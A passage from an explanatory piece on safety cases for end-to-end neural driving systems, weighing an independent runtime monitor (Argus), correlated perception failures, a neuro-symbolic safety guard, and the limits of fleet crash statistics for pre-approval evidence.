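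The monitor needs its own perception system to locate other road users, so engineers again have a component they can measure. If they assume that the network never brakes, the monitor's errors alone determine the crash rate, and ISCaP applies to the monitor much as it would to any other detector. To count the network's own driving as protection, they must estimate how often both fail together. If each fails to react to one stopped car in 10,000, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million approaches, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise that to once in a million. Argus relies on camera images, as do the networks it checks, so a monitor with lidar or radar would be easier to defend.

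Good perception does not make the checker sufficient either. Wang and colleagues' formal safety guarantee assumes that both perception and motion predictions are accurate. When they gave Argus the simulator's exact data on its surroundings, collisions fell by 57%, only slightly more than without those data. Most of the remaining crashes must therefore have other causes, such as pedestrians who don't walk at the constant speed the monitor assumes. Argus's recall of 0.94 measures how often it took over in the three seconds before a violation, not how often the takeover prevented a crash. More than a third of the takeovers were unnecessary.

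*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which five traffic-safety rules limit the throttle, brakes and steering of a finished network. Task success rose by 15% on a benchmark of unusual situations. But the guard gets its information about the scene from the same network, so if the network fails to detect a car, the guard probably will too.

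Fleet statistics, such as Waymo's crash records, can be collected without access to the network's internals, but they are available only after release and may not apply to a retrained version. The UN rules require the manufacturer to show before approval that the system poses no unreasonable risk, so fleet data can confirm a safety case but can't replace it.

An independent checker is the most promising of these options because it alone lets engineers use errors that happen often enough to be counted before release. Engineers would still need scenario tests to show that the checker's takeovers prevent crashes, and a new set of tests whenever retraining changes how the supervised network drives.
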